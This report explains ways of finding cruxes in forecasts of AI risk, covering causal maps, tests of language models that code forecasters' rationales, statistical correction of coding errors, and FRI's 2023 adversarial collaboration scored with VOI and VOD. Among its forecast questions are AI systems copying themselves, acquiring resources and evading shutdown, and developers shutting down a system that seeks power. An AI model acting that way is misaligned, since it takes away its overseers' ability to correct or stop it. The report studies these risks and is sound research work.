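Researchers can also use causal maps to find out who agrees with whom. Tegarden, Tegarden and Sheetz (2009), in *Cognitive factions in a top management team*, worked with the 13 senior managers of an information technology firm. The managers agreed on a list of strategic factors and their definitions, then each drew a map using them. The researchers looked for subgroups whose maps had causal relationships in common and merged each subgroup's maps into one. They then compared which factors each faction treated as givens, means or ends, and which causal paths connected them.

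*Cognitive Factions in a Top Management Team* reports that the factions were related to the managers' roles, which suggests that people in different parts of a company come to hold different theories of how it works. The study covered only one team, though, so the pattern could be specific to that firm.

Most studies of AI rationales divide people into high and low forecasters and then compare their reasons. A study could instead group people with similar causal maps and then compare their forecasts. If people in the same group made similar forecasts, the arrows that differ between groups would be good candidate cruxes. If each group contained the full range of forecasts, the disagreement would have to come from something the maps leave out, such as how likely people think each cause is to occur.

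### How well language models extract maps

Coding by hand is slow, and since 2024 several teams have tested whether language models can do it. The results depend heavily on what the models have to recover.

Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, gave models 53 short tasks, most of which involved turning a passage into a diagram. To pass, a model had to match the expected concepts, directions and signs exactly. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 89%. When a task limited the number of links, cloud-based models exceeded the limit 33% of the time. All the models also had trouble with a text in which one thing affected another through an unstated intermediate step. The rationale "as AI improves, safeguards will catch up" has the same structure, because the writer may have an unstated step in mind, such as warning signs.

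Saklad and colleagues set a harder task. They collected 292 academic papers whose authors had each drawn a causal diagram, removed the diagrams and explicit references to them, and asked ten models to reconstruct them from the text. The diagrams averaged 25 concepts and 37 arrows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall. Its precision for arrows, the share of its arrows that were valid, was 0.85, but its recall, the share of the authors' arrows that it found, was only 0.31. (Both figures allow partial credit, and recall gives more weight to important arrows.)

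Precision was high partly because an arrow could earn credit if either the diagram or the text supported it. Depending on the model, 85% to 90% of arrows had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched an arrow in the diagram. The models mostly reported real causal claims, but often not the ones the authors chose to diagram. They almost never reversed cause and effect. Scores were about half as high for papers that mentioned the fewest of their diagram's concepts as for papers that mentioned nearly all of them.

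These results also show a weakness in structural Hamming distance. Claude Opus 4.5's maps differed from the authors' by 47 arrows on average. A map with no arrows would have scored better than every model in the main test, because it would have missed all 37 of the authors' arrows but added no wrong ones.

The low recall is the more worrying result for research on cruxes, because an analyst looks for arrows that appear in one person's map but not in another's. If a model misses most of what a writer believes, many of the apparent differences will be the model's omissions. Rationales might be easier to map than academic papers, which are far longer and have more complicated diagrams, but a 92-word rationale gives much less evidence of what its author believes. The models in both studies predate those of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

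Causal Map (2025) summarises a test on material closer to rationales. Its researchers used GPT-4 to code 163 statements from interviews about an agriculture and nutrition programme. Human raters checked whether each link was a real causal claim with the right cause, effect and direction, and whether the model had mistaken a hypothetical for a claim. The model produced 180 links, of which 84% were fully correct. With part of a codebook from earlier human coding, it produced 172, of which 87% were correct. Both versions yielded about 150 correct links, so the codebook seems to have reduced errors without increasing the number of correct links.

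That test could not measure recall properly, because people reasonably disagree about how finely to divide a text into claims. The researchers instead compared the number of links the model found with the number in the human coding. The test was also small, with an informal rating process and fairly easy texts. The model did not separately record whether each link was positive or negative, so an analyst would have to infer from labels such as "employment" and "unemployment" whether two people disagreed about the direction of an effect. Causal Map considers the method suitable for building a body of evidence that people can check, but not for deciding an important question on the basis of one unchecked link. A crux may be a single unchecked link, so someone should read the original sentence before putting the crux to forecasters.

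Two models can also draw quite different maps of the same text. Panda and colleagues had models map a newspaper essay about ChatGPT by Kissinger and two co-authors. The models listed the nouns, kept those that can increase or decrease, and then looked for a causal link between each pair, quoting the text as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15 concepts and GPT-4.1 produced 20. The combined map had 24, so only 11 concepts appeared in both (15 + 20 − 24). If the maps had come from two forecasters, they would have looked like evidence of a substantial disagreement. The team also compared a model's map of a single paragraph of the essay with one drawn by a person. Both maps settled into the same cycle, but the team did not report precision or recall.

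One difficulty is deciding when two maps mean the same thing. If one map uses "oversight" and another uses "safeguards", the two words may name the same concept, but an exact comparison would count every arrow attached to them as a difference. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) designed measures that allow for such near matches. They compared these measures with human judgements, which they turned into scores using the Elo chess rating system. The measures partly agreed with people, but even the best missed distinctions that people noticed.

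### Maps of the AI debate drawn by hand

People working on AI safety had begun to map their own disagreements long before these tests. In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the important and controversial hypotheses in AI alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah was a PhD student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). The hypotheses include whether advanced AI will act like an agent with its own goals, whether its abilities will jump suddenly, and whether existing machine learning methods can scale up to general intelligence. Arrows connect the hypotheses to each other and to proposed solutions.

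Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that most people in the field accepted, such as that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Their map therefore shows only candidate cruxes, which helps insiders, but sceptics outside the field may reject a premise it omits. Its arrows show which hypotheses bear on which others, so it is closer to a map of arguments than to a causal map in Axelrod's sense. It contains no probabilities.

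*List of disagreements in AI safety*, an outline on a personal wiki, arranges much of the same material as nested questions. It defines cruxes as the innermost questions, the smallest set that determines the answers to the rest. For example, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI companies will share much of what they learn. The outline traces this to a disagreement about how many major insights it will take to build general AI, because even Hanson would expect little sharing if it took only a few.

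An outline makes it harder to see when one question affects several debates. For example, the question of whether intelligence has a simple, intelligible structure appears under three headings: when AGI will arrive, how likely disaster is, and which kind of safety research is promising. A map could show the question once, with an arrow to each debate. Septer and colleagues' results suggest that such a question deserves special attention. According to the outline, many of these disputes also seem to come down to intuitions, with few concrete examples for either side to examine. Tracing those disputes back through a map may not lead to anything people can test.

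The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to turn Cottier and Shah's diagram into a working model. Its 2022 report, by Sam Clarke, Cottier and five others, covers analogies for AI, routes to human-level machine intelligence, how quickly systems might then improve, whether they could develop unintended goals, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control. The team built the model in Analytica, a decision-analysis program that can take probabilities and calculate their consequences. But the report mainly presents the model's structure, and the team did not enter forecasts from people who disagree.

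In 2023, two members of the team and one of Analytica's developers published a much smaller, quantitative model. They based it on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The argument has only six steps, so a reader can enter a probability for each and compare the result with someone else's. The full MTAIR model would have required a very large number of estimates from each expert, many about subjects outside their field.

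## How coding errors change the result

Conclusions from tags, premises and causal maps are only as reliable as the coding. Coding errors do the most harm when they are more common in one group than in the other, and agreement between coders, the usual measure of coding quality, can't show whether this has happened.

### What agreement between coders shows

Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and mark whether each one cites slow adoption. Both say yes to 30 and no to 50. They split on the other 20, with each coder alone in saying yes to 10. They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each says yes 40% of the time, so coders who tagged at random at that rate would both say yes to 16% of rationales (0.4 × 0.4) and no to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and so agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

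κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

Kappa can be low for a rare driver even when coders seldom disagree. If each coder tags only 10 of the 100 rationales and they agree on 90, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern when they independently coded texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of texts had the label, and the three coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts but scored below 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two coders.

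Kappa measures only how much coders agree, so it can't detect errors they share. If both coders tag "AI will improve slowly" as slow adoption, the mistake counts as agreement. Training coders together can raise kappa by teaching them the same wrong rule.

### How errors hide or create a difference

To measure accuracy, an analyst needs a sample of rationales with trusted tags. Sensitivity is the share of rationales citing a driver that the coder tags. Specificity is the share of rationales not citing it that the coder leaves untagged. If the true rate is *θ*, the rate the analyst sees will on average be

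sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

If a coder has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, true rates of 20% and 40% appear as 26% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. When error rates are the same in both groups and the coder does better than chance, coding errors can weaken a real difference but can't, on average, reverse it or create a false one.

Unequal error rates can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 30% of the rationales in each group cite a driver, and the coding has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both groups but a specificity of 0.90 for high forecasters and 0.98 for low forecasters. The driver will be coded as present in 34% of the high forecasters' rationales and about 28% of the low forecasters', which makes it look like a candidate crux. Collecting more rationales doesn't remove this error and makes it more likely to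 be mistaken for a real difference. With 100 rationales in each group, an analyst would probably dismiss the difference as noise, but with 1,000 in each, it would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

A tagger can have different error rates for two groups without being biased towards either, because a longer rationale gives it more chances to apply a tag wrongly. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly tagging each 50-word passage, its specificity is 0.98 for a 50-word rationale but about 0.90 for a 250-word one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). LEAP's superforecasters write longer rationales than its experts, so a comparison between them could easily have this problem. Comparing rationales of similar length would help detect it.

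A tagger with fewer errors can distort an estimate more if those errors fall mostly on one group. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. A tagger that mislabelled a random 15% of records produced an estimate of 0.62. A second tagger was 93.6% accurate but produced an estimate of 0.37, because it missed 25% of the side effects among patients who took the drug and only 1% among those who did not. A third, 93.8% accurate, missed far more among patients who did not take the drug and produced an estimate of 1.43.

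### Correcting the counts

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

*θ* = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the example above, the correction gives (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 30% for the high forecasters and (0.284 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 30% for the low forecasters, so the false crux disappears.

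The analyst has to estimate error rates separately for each group. Using the average specificity of 0.94 to correct both groups would give 33.3% and 26.7%, which widens the false gap from 5.6 to 6.7 points.

The formula assumes that the error rates in the hand-coded sample also hold for the other rationales. The driver need not be equally common in both, as Lee and colleagues point out, so an analyst can look for extra examples of a rare driver to measure sensitivity. Those examples should be as hard to recognise as typical ones. The analyst also has to check untagged rationales, because reviewing only finished output, as the students did with PEEL's final 200 chains, can't show how much a model missed.

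*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is close to zero. The correction also can't help when a tagger finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' work in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but a model reported none, so the corrected estimate was zero or less.

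Error rates estimated from a small sample are also uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handles this uncertainty well. Its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by varying both the sample of papers and these error rates 10,000 times. They acknowledged that their correction assumes the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

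Hand-coding alone sometimes gives a more precise estimate than corrected machine labels. Lee and colleagues compare the two for a fixed number of human labels and unlimited machine labels. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that corrected machine labels can be more precise only if both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.9, the true rate must also be between about 17% and 83%, and many drivers fall outside that range.

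### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, the largest test of machine coding, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from published research. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, once with the models' labels and once with human labels. Comparing drivers involves nearly the same kind of hypothesis.

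Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50% of the time. These rates give equal weight to errors where a real difference exists and errors where none does. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

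An analyst could also search for a model and prompt that give a desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues found a model and prompt that produced one. They could still do this for about 70% when they used only the seven best models.

These models are one to two generations behind those of late 2026, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. The test is also strict, because a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a changed conclusion. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

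Yang and Wang found similar problems when they used eight models to reanalyse two published studies. In a trial of a literacy programme, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. In a study of Russian state television, officials were more likely to appear in good economic news than in bad when people labelled the data, but two of the eight models reversed that result. Choosing the model that agrees best with people doesn't solve the problem, because in the literacy trial the model whose scores correlated most with the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to theirs.

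Small changes to the instructions can also change the labels. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, had GPT-4o mini sort questions by the kind of answer they require, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found that a fuller codebook for political events raised the average score of four small models from 0.457 to 0.633 out of 1. But reversing the order of that codebook's entries, without changing any definitions, changed 21% of the labels.

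One reason may be that models rely on what a label normally means. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached each definition in a codebook to a different label. On reports of American protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the new pairings only 11% of the time and the original ones 56% of the time. Further training on human-labelled examples made it keep to the original pairings more often. A person might also suspect a misprint in such a codebook, so the test is somewhat artificial. Still, an analyst who gives a familiar phrase such as "slow progress" an unusual definition can't assume that a model will follow it.

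Nakamura and colleagues report more encouraging results for newer models, up to GPT-5.5. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, and rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64. Much of what looks like model error may therefore come from unclear texts or instructions.

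This is compatible with the results of Baumann and colleagues, who tested whether conclusions changed after removing texts on which human annotators disagreed. They found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The human coders in the newer study also had no training for the tasks, so matching them is a modest standard. A recent model may match a careful person's overall agreement and still make more mistakes on one group's rationales.

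### Combining human and machine labels

A simple way to remove bias is to hand-code a random sample from each group and measure the model's average error. Suppose the model tags 34% of the high forecasters' rationales. In a sample of 500, it wrongly tags 35 and misses 15, so it overcounts by 20, or 4 points, and the corrected rate is 30%. Suppose it also tags 28.4% of the low forecasters' rationales. In a sample of 500, it wrongly tags 7 and misses 15, so it undercounts by 8, or 1.6 points, and the corrected rate is again 30%.

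Combining 1,000 hand-coded rationales with the model's labels for a very large collection gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points for the difference between the groups. The hand-coded rationales alone would give a margin of 5.7 points. For a single LEAP question, though, the expert rationales would total only about 31,000 words even if all 339 experts answered, so an analyst could hand-code all of them and save the models for larger collections.

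*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) generalises the idea in a method called design-based supervised learning. A statistical model predicts the human label for every text, using the machine label and other information. The researcher then replaces each label with

prediction + (human label − prediction) / *π*

if a person coded the text, where *π* was the text's chance of selection, and with the prediction alone otherwise. When people code a random 10%, each error they find counts ten times, to represent similar errors in texts they did not read. The method doesn't need the model's error rates to be the same for all texts, but it does need known selection probabilities. An analyst who hand-codes whichever rationales look interesting can't use it.

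Tests of these corrections give mixed results. Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10% of the time with 100 human labels alone, and 30% to 40% of the time when they added machine labels without a correction. Corrections also reduced false positives, but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall error, about 20%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) measured the accuracy of the estimates rather than their statistical significance, and found that corrected estimates usually beat those from a small expert sample alone. Design-based supervised learning did worse on one dataset, and the researchers could not identify why.

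In a crux analysis, missing a real difference may be a more serious error than reporting a false one. Researchers can later use conditional forecasts to reject a false candidate crux, but they can't test one they failed to notice. It therefore makes sense to keep a fairly long list of candidates and avoid describing any as established.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes that assumption by having an expert review some of the texts that ordinary coders have labelled. The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagree but must also review a random share of those where they agree, since any shared mistakes would be there. In experiments, the method reduced error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the ordinary coders' labels were informative.

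### Reruns and agreement among models

Running the same prompt again shows whether a model's answers are stable, but the model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore treats repeated judgements by one model as correlated. If the correlation between runs is 0.8, ten runs contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, because 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Asking models which texts are difficult doesn't help much either. One model rated all 250 items at the two easiest levels.

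Using several models is better, but models that learned from similar data can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, especially among the more accurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

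High agreement between two models doesn't on its own show that they are accurate, because they may make the same errors. With a yes-or-no tag, two models that are both wrong about a rationale always give the same answer, so it matters whether they fail on the same rationales. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of rationales and both be wrong on 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every rationale and both be wrong on 10%.

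Nakamura and colleagues found much more disagreement among models on texts that also divided people, and they recommend using it to choose texts for human review. For rationales that remain ambiguous, they suggest calculating the result twice, first counting them all as not citing the driver and then as citing it. Suppose 25% of high forecasters clearly cite a driver and another 10% might, while 15% of low forecasters clearly cite it and another 6% might. The ranges are 25–35% and 15–21%, so high forecasters cite it more often however the ambiguous rationales are counted. If 12% of low forecasters' rationales were ambiguous instead, their range would reach 27%, the two ranges would overlap, and the difference would no longer be certain.

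### When the codebook assumes a theory of the debate

Even coders who make no mistakes can produce a misleading result if the codebook has the wrong categories. Suppose an analyst thinks the debate is about whether change will be fast or slow, and creates one tag for "slowness". Coders apply it to 40% of low forecasters and 40% of high forecasters, so the analyst finds no difference. But if 35% of low forecasters mean that AI will improve slowly and 5% mean that companies will adopt it slowly, while high forecasters have the opposite split, the single tag hides two differences of 30 points. Kappa would not reveal the problem, because it would be 1 if every coder applied the tag correctly.

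Making a codebook clearer can also increase agreement without making the categories more useful. Nakamura and colleagues note that a rule to code every unclear case as zero may improve agreement but reduce validity. The problem can be worse with language models, because a model may apply its own everyday version of a concept instead of the codebook's definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes some simple checks, such as whether a model assigns the right label to a definition copied directly from the codebook.

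If the same model proposes the drivers and tags them, its assumptions go unchecked at both stages. Karger and colleagues reduced that risk by having people revise the list and a second model do the tagging. Someone from each camp could also write a codebook independently, and coders could apply both. A candidate crux that appears under only one codebook may reflect how that codebook's author sees the debate.

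### What a published crux analysis should report

A reader can judge a claimed difference between groups only if the analyst publishes enough about the coding:

- the full codebook, the prompts, the exact model versions, and every combination the analyst tried, including those that gave other answers;
- how the analyst chose the hand-coded sample, who coded it and how they settled disagreements;
- raw agreement and kappa for each driver, since an average can hide poor agreement on the one that matters;
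- sensitivity and specificity for each group, with the number of rationales behind each estimate;
- the difference between groups before and after correction, with confidence intervals that include uncertainty about the error rates;
- whether the difference survives another model, a reworded prompt, a reordered codebook and a comparison of rationales of similar length;
- how many rationales remained ambiguous, and the result when all of them count as yes or as no.

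Finding no significant difference in error rates between the groups does not rule out a false crux. If each group has 70 rationales that don't cite the driver, a standard test would fail to detect the gap between specificities of 0.90 and 0.98 about half the time, and that gap was enough to create the false crux described earlier.

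## Testing a candidate crux with conditional forecasts

Even well-coded rationales yield only candidate cruxes. To test one, researchers ask the people who disagree what they would forecast if they knew the answer to the crux question. FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk used this test, and FRI knows of no earlier project that scored questions about AI this way.

### Turning an idea into numbers

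Participants and researchers in that project proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI's team turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions and asked for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. Participants answered 33 flash questions in all. They also spent about an hour on each of four in-depth questions, some of which were more careful versions of flash questions.

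One in-depth question began as the worry that AI systems will escape human control. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves without human help, can acquire the resources they need, and can evade attempts to shut them down. The question provides for a panel of experts if projects reach different conclusions.

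Each forecaster gives three numbers: the probability of catastrophe now (*a*), the probability that the answer will be yes (*q*), and the probability of catastrophe if it is (*a*₁). The forecast for a no follows from these:

*a*₀ = (*a* − *q a*₁) / (1 − *q*).

In the data file from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and gave a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance of resolving yes. Her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% if the answer were yes, so it must also stay at 3% if the answer were no. Learning the answer would therefore give her no information about catastrophe.

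Researchers can also ask for the fourth number directly, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* software has a separate function for that case. Asking takes longer, but it lets researchers check whether the four numbers are consistent with one another.

### The formulas for VOI and VOD

Rosenberg and colleagues measure changes on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a forecaster loses on average, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by forecasting *y* when the right probability is *x*:

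KL(*x*, *y*) = *x* log₁₀(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log₁₀((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

The value of information is the expected divergence between the forecaster's later and present forecasts:

VOI = *q* KL(*a*₁, *a*) + (1 − *q*) KL(*a*₀, *a*).

A question that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would have the highest possible VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues report each VOI as a percentage of that maximum, because a forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance has much less uncertainty to resolve than one who gives it 25%.

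For the value of discrimination, they add the divergences in both directions between two forecasters. The sum simplifies to the gap between their probabilities times the gap between their log odds:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × [log₁₀(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log₁₀(*b*/(1 − *b*))].

The two forecasters usually disagree about how likely a yes is, so the formula needs a single pooled probability, *p*. To get it, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds and convert it back to a probability. Then

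VOD = *D*(*a*, *b*) − [*p D*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *p*) *D*(*a*₀, *b*₀)].

A positive VOD means that the two should disagree less once they know the answer.

Suppose a sceptic and a concerned forecaster give these answers:

| | Chance of yes | Forecast now | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| Concerned | 40% | 20% | 28% | 14.7% |
| Gap | | 19 points | 23 points | 14.1 points |

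Their odds of a yes are 1/9 and 2/3, with a geometric mean of about 0.27, so the pooled probability is 21.4%. The expected gap is 0.214 × 23 + 0.786 × 14.1 ≈ 16.0 points, three fewer than now. (A simple average of their probabilities, 25%, would make it 16.3.)

On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement is 0.265 now, 0.200 after a yes and 0.210 after a no. The VOD is about 0.057, or 21.5% of the present disagreement. After a yes, the gap in percentage points grows but the logarithmic measure falls, because the sceptic's forecast rises fivefold while the concerned forecaster's rises by less than half. Readers therefore need to know which measure was used when someone claims that two people "converged".

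A question can also change both people's forecasts without bringing them closer together on average. Suppose the sceptic also gives the crux a 40% chance, and would move to 2% after a yes and 0.33% after a no. The sceptic's VOI is then 6.0% of its maximum, and the concerned forecaster's is 2.6%. In each of FRI's groups, the median forecaster's VOI for that group's best question resolving by 2030 was lower than both figures. But the gap would be 26 points after a yes and 14.3 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 14.3 ≈ 19 points, the same as at the start, and VOD is slightly negative. Learning the answer isn't expected to narrow the gap because the two people now agree on how likely the crux is.

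### What happened in the 2023 project

The project had 22 participants and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

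Sceptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for concerned participants. The sceptics had additional reading and three question sessions with experts on AI risk, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

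The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Some of this movement came from outside the discussions. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited that response. Another had learned that *Homo sapiens* was less destructive to other human species than they had thought. How much the discussions contributed is unknown, because there was no comparison group that followed the same news but did not talk to opponents.

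Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars whether such a project had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists in these projects can usually run the test they have agreed on, whereas most of FRI's questions will not resolve until 2030. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) is about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

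### The strongest crux

The question about METR was the best convergent crux. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The in-depth version of the question was the most convergent for 33 pairs, and the flash version for another 16. The next-best question was the most convergent for only seven.

In the median pair, a sceptic called Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and would move to 0.22% if it did. Yael thought the chance was 31.5%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found them and 19.4% if it did not. Their gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. The pooled probability that METR finds the abilities is 22%, so the case where it does not has more influence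 on the result.

FRI reports that the question would remove 5.35% of this pair's disagreement, narrowing the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. The percentage is right on the logarithmic measure, but the 21.48 appears to come from taking 5.35% off the original gap. Weighting the two later gaps by the pooled probability instead gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%. By either figure, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks should narrow the median pair's gap by only about one point.

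The groups' forecasts would not converge on a midpoint. If METR finds nothing by 2030, the concerned participants will be somewhat less worried, because several years of progress will have passed without these abilities appearing. If METR does find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thinks there is only a 1% chance of this happening.

The sceptics would learn much more if the concerned group were right about the odds. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities of a yes, the median for the METR question rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second among the sceptics' questions. But the concerned group's median VOI for the same question fell by more than 40% when calculated with the sceptics' probabilities.

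The median also hides large differences between pairs. For a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley, the same question would be expected to remove 23% of the disagreement. Flint gives a yes a 1% chance and Riley gives it 55%, and VOD uses a pooled probability of 10%, which neither of them believes. The expected reduction would be 27% using Flint's probability but only 2% using Riley's.

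### Questions that moved one side or neither

This table shows how the median participants answered some of the other questions. The last column gives the median share, across the 121 pairs, of the disagreement that the answer would remove. A negative number means the answer would add to the disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Disagreement removed |
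| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 5.35% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.11% |
| Hundredfold gain in AI efficiency within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.00% |
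| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | −1.01% |
| US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 20% / 22.9% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −7.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person and its numbers may not fit together.

Both groups cared most about whether people they already trusted would change their minds, but their other top questions differed. The concerned participants' were about war, METR's findings and a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies, AI interference in elections, and developers having to shut down an expensive system because it sought power. The sceptics' questions match what they had written, since many thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and wanted to see dangerous behaviour rather than read arguments that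 it was likely.

Economic growth was a much weaker crux than its prominence in public debate suggests. More than half of each group saw no connection between 4% growth in the United States and the risk from AI. Some participants pointed out that the country had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Others thought AI-driven growth could be reassuring, because it would show that people could control the technology, or alarming, because it would show how capable AI had become.

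Many capability milestones did little better. The median member of each group would not change their forecast if AI wrote five published review articles and five top-ten phone apps. The coding question had some value for the concerned participants but none for the median sceptic. Robotics was a partial exception, since knowing whether an AI could assemble a complicated model car would remove 2.8% of the disagreement for the median pair.

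The answer to the policy question could widen the disagreement. Every concerned participant would be less worried if the United States adopted the policies, while the median sceptic's forecast would stay the same whether or not it did. The sceptics thought adoption unlikely, and pooling the two groups' medians gives it a 36% chance. The United States is therefore more likely not to adopt the policies, which would raise the concerned group's forecasts.

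These rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled each group with replacement and re-ranked the questions each time. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the leading question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of many lower questions was mostly noise.

### Disagreements beyond 2030

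Since no question about the years to 2030 explained much of the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for longer-term disagreements in the rationales and in a separate survey. They identified four:

- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for advanced AI;
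- how well society will respond to the dangers.

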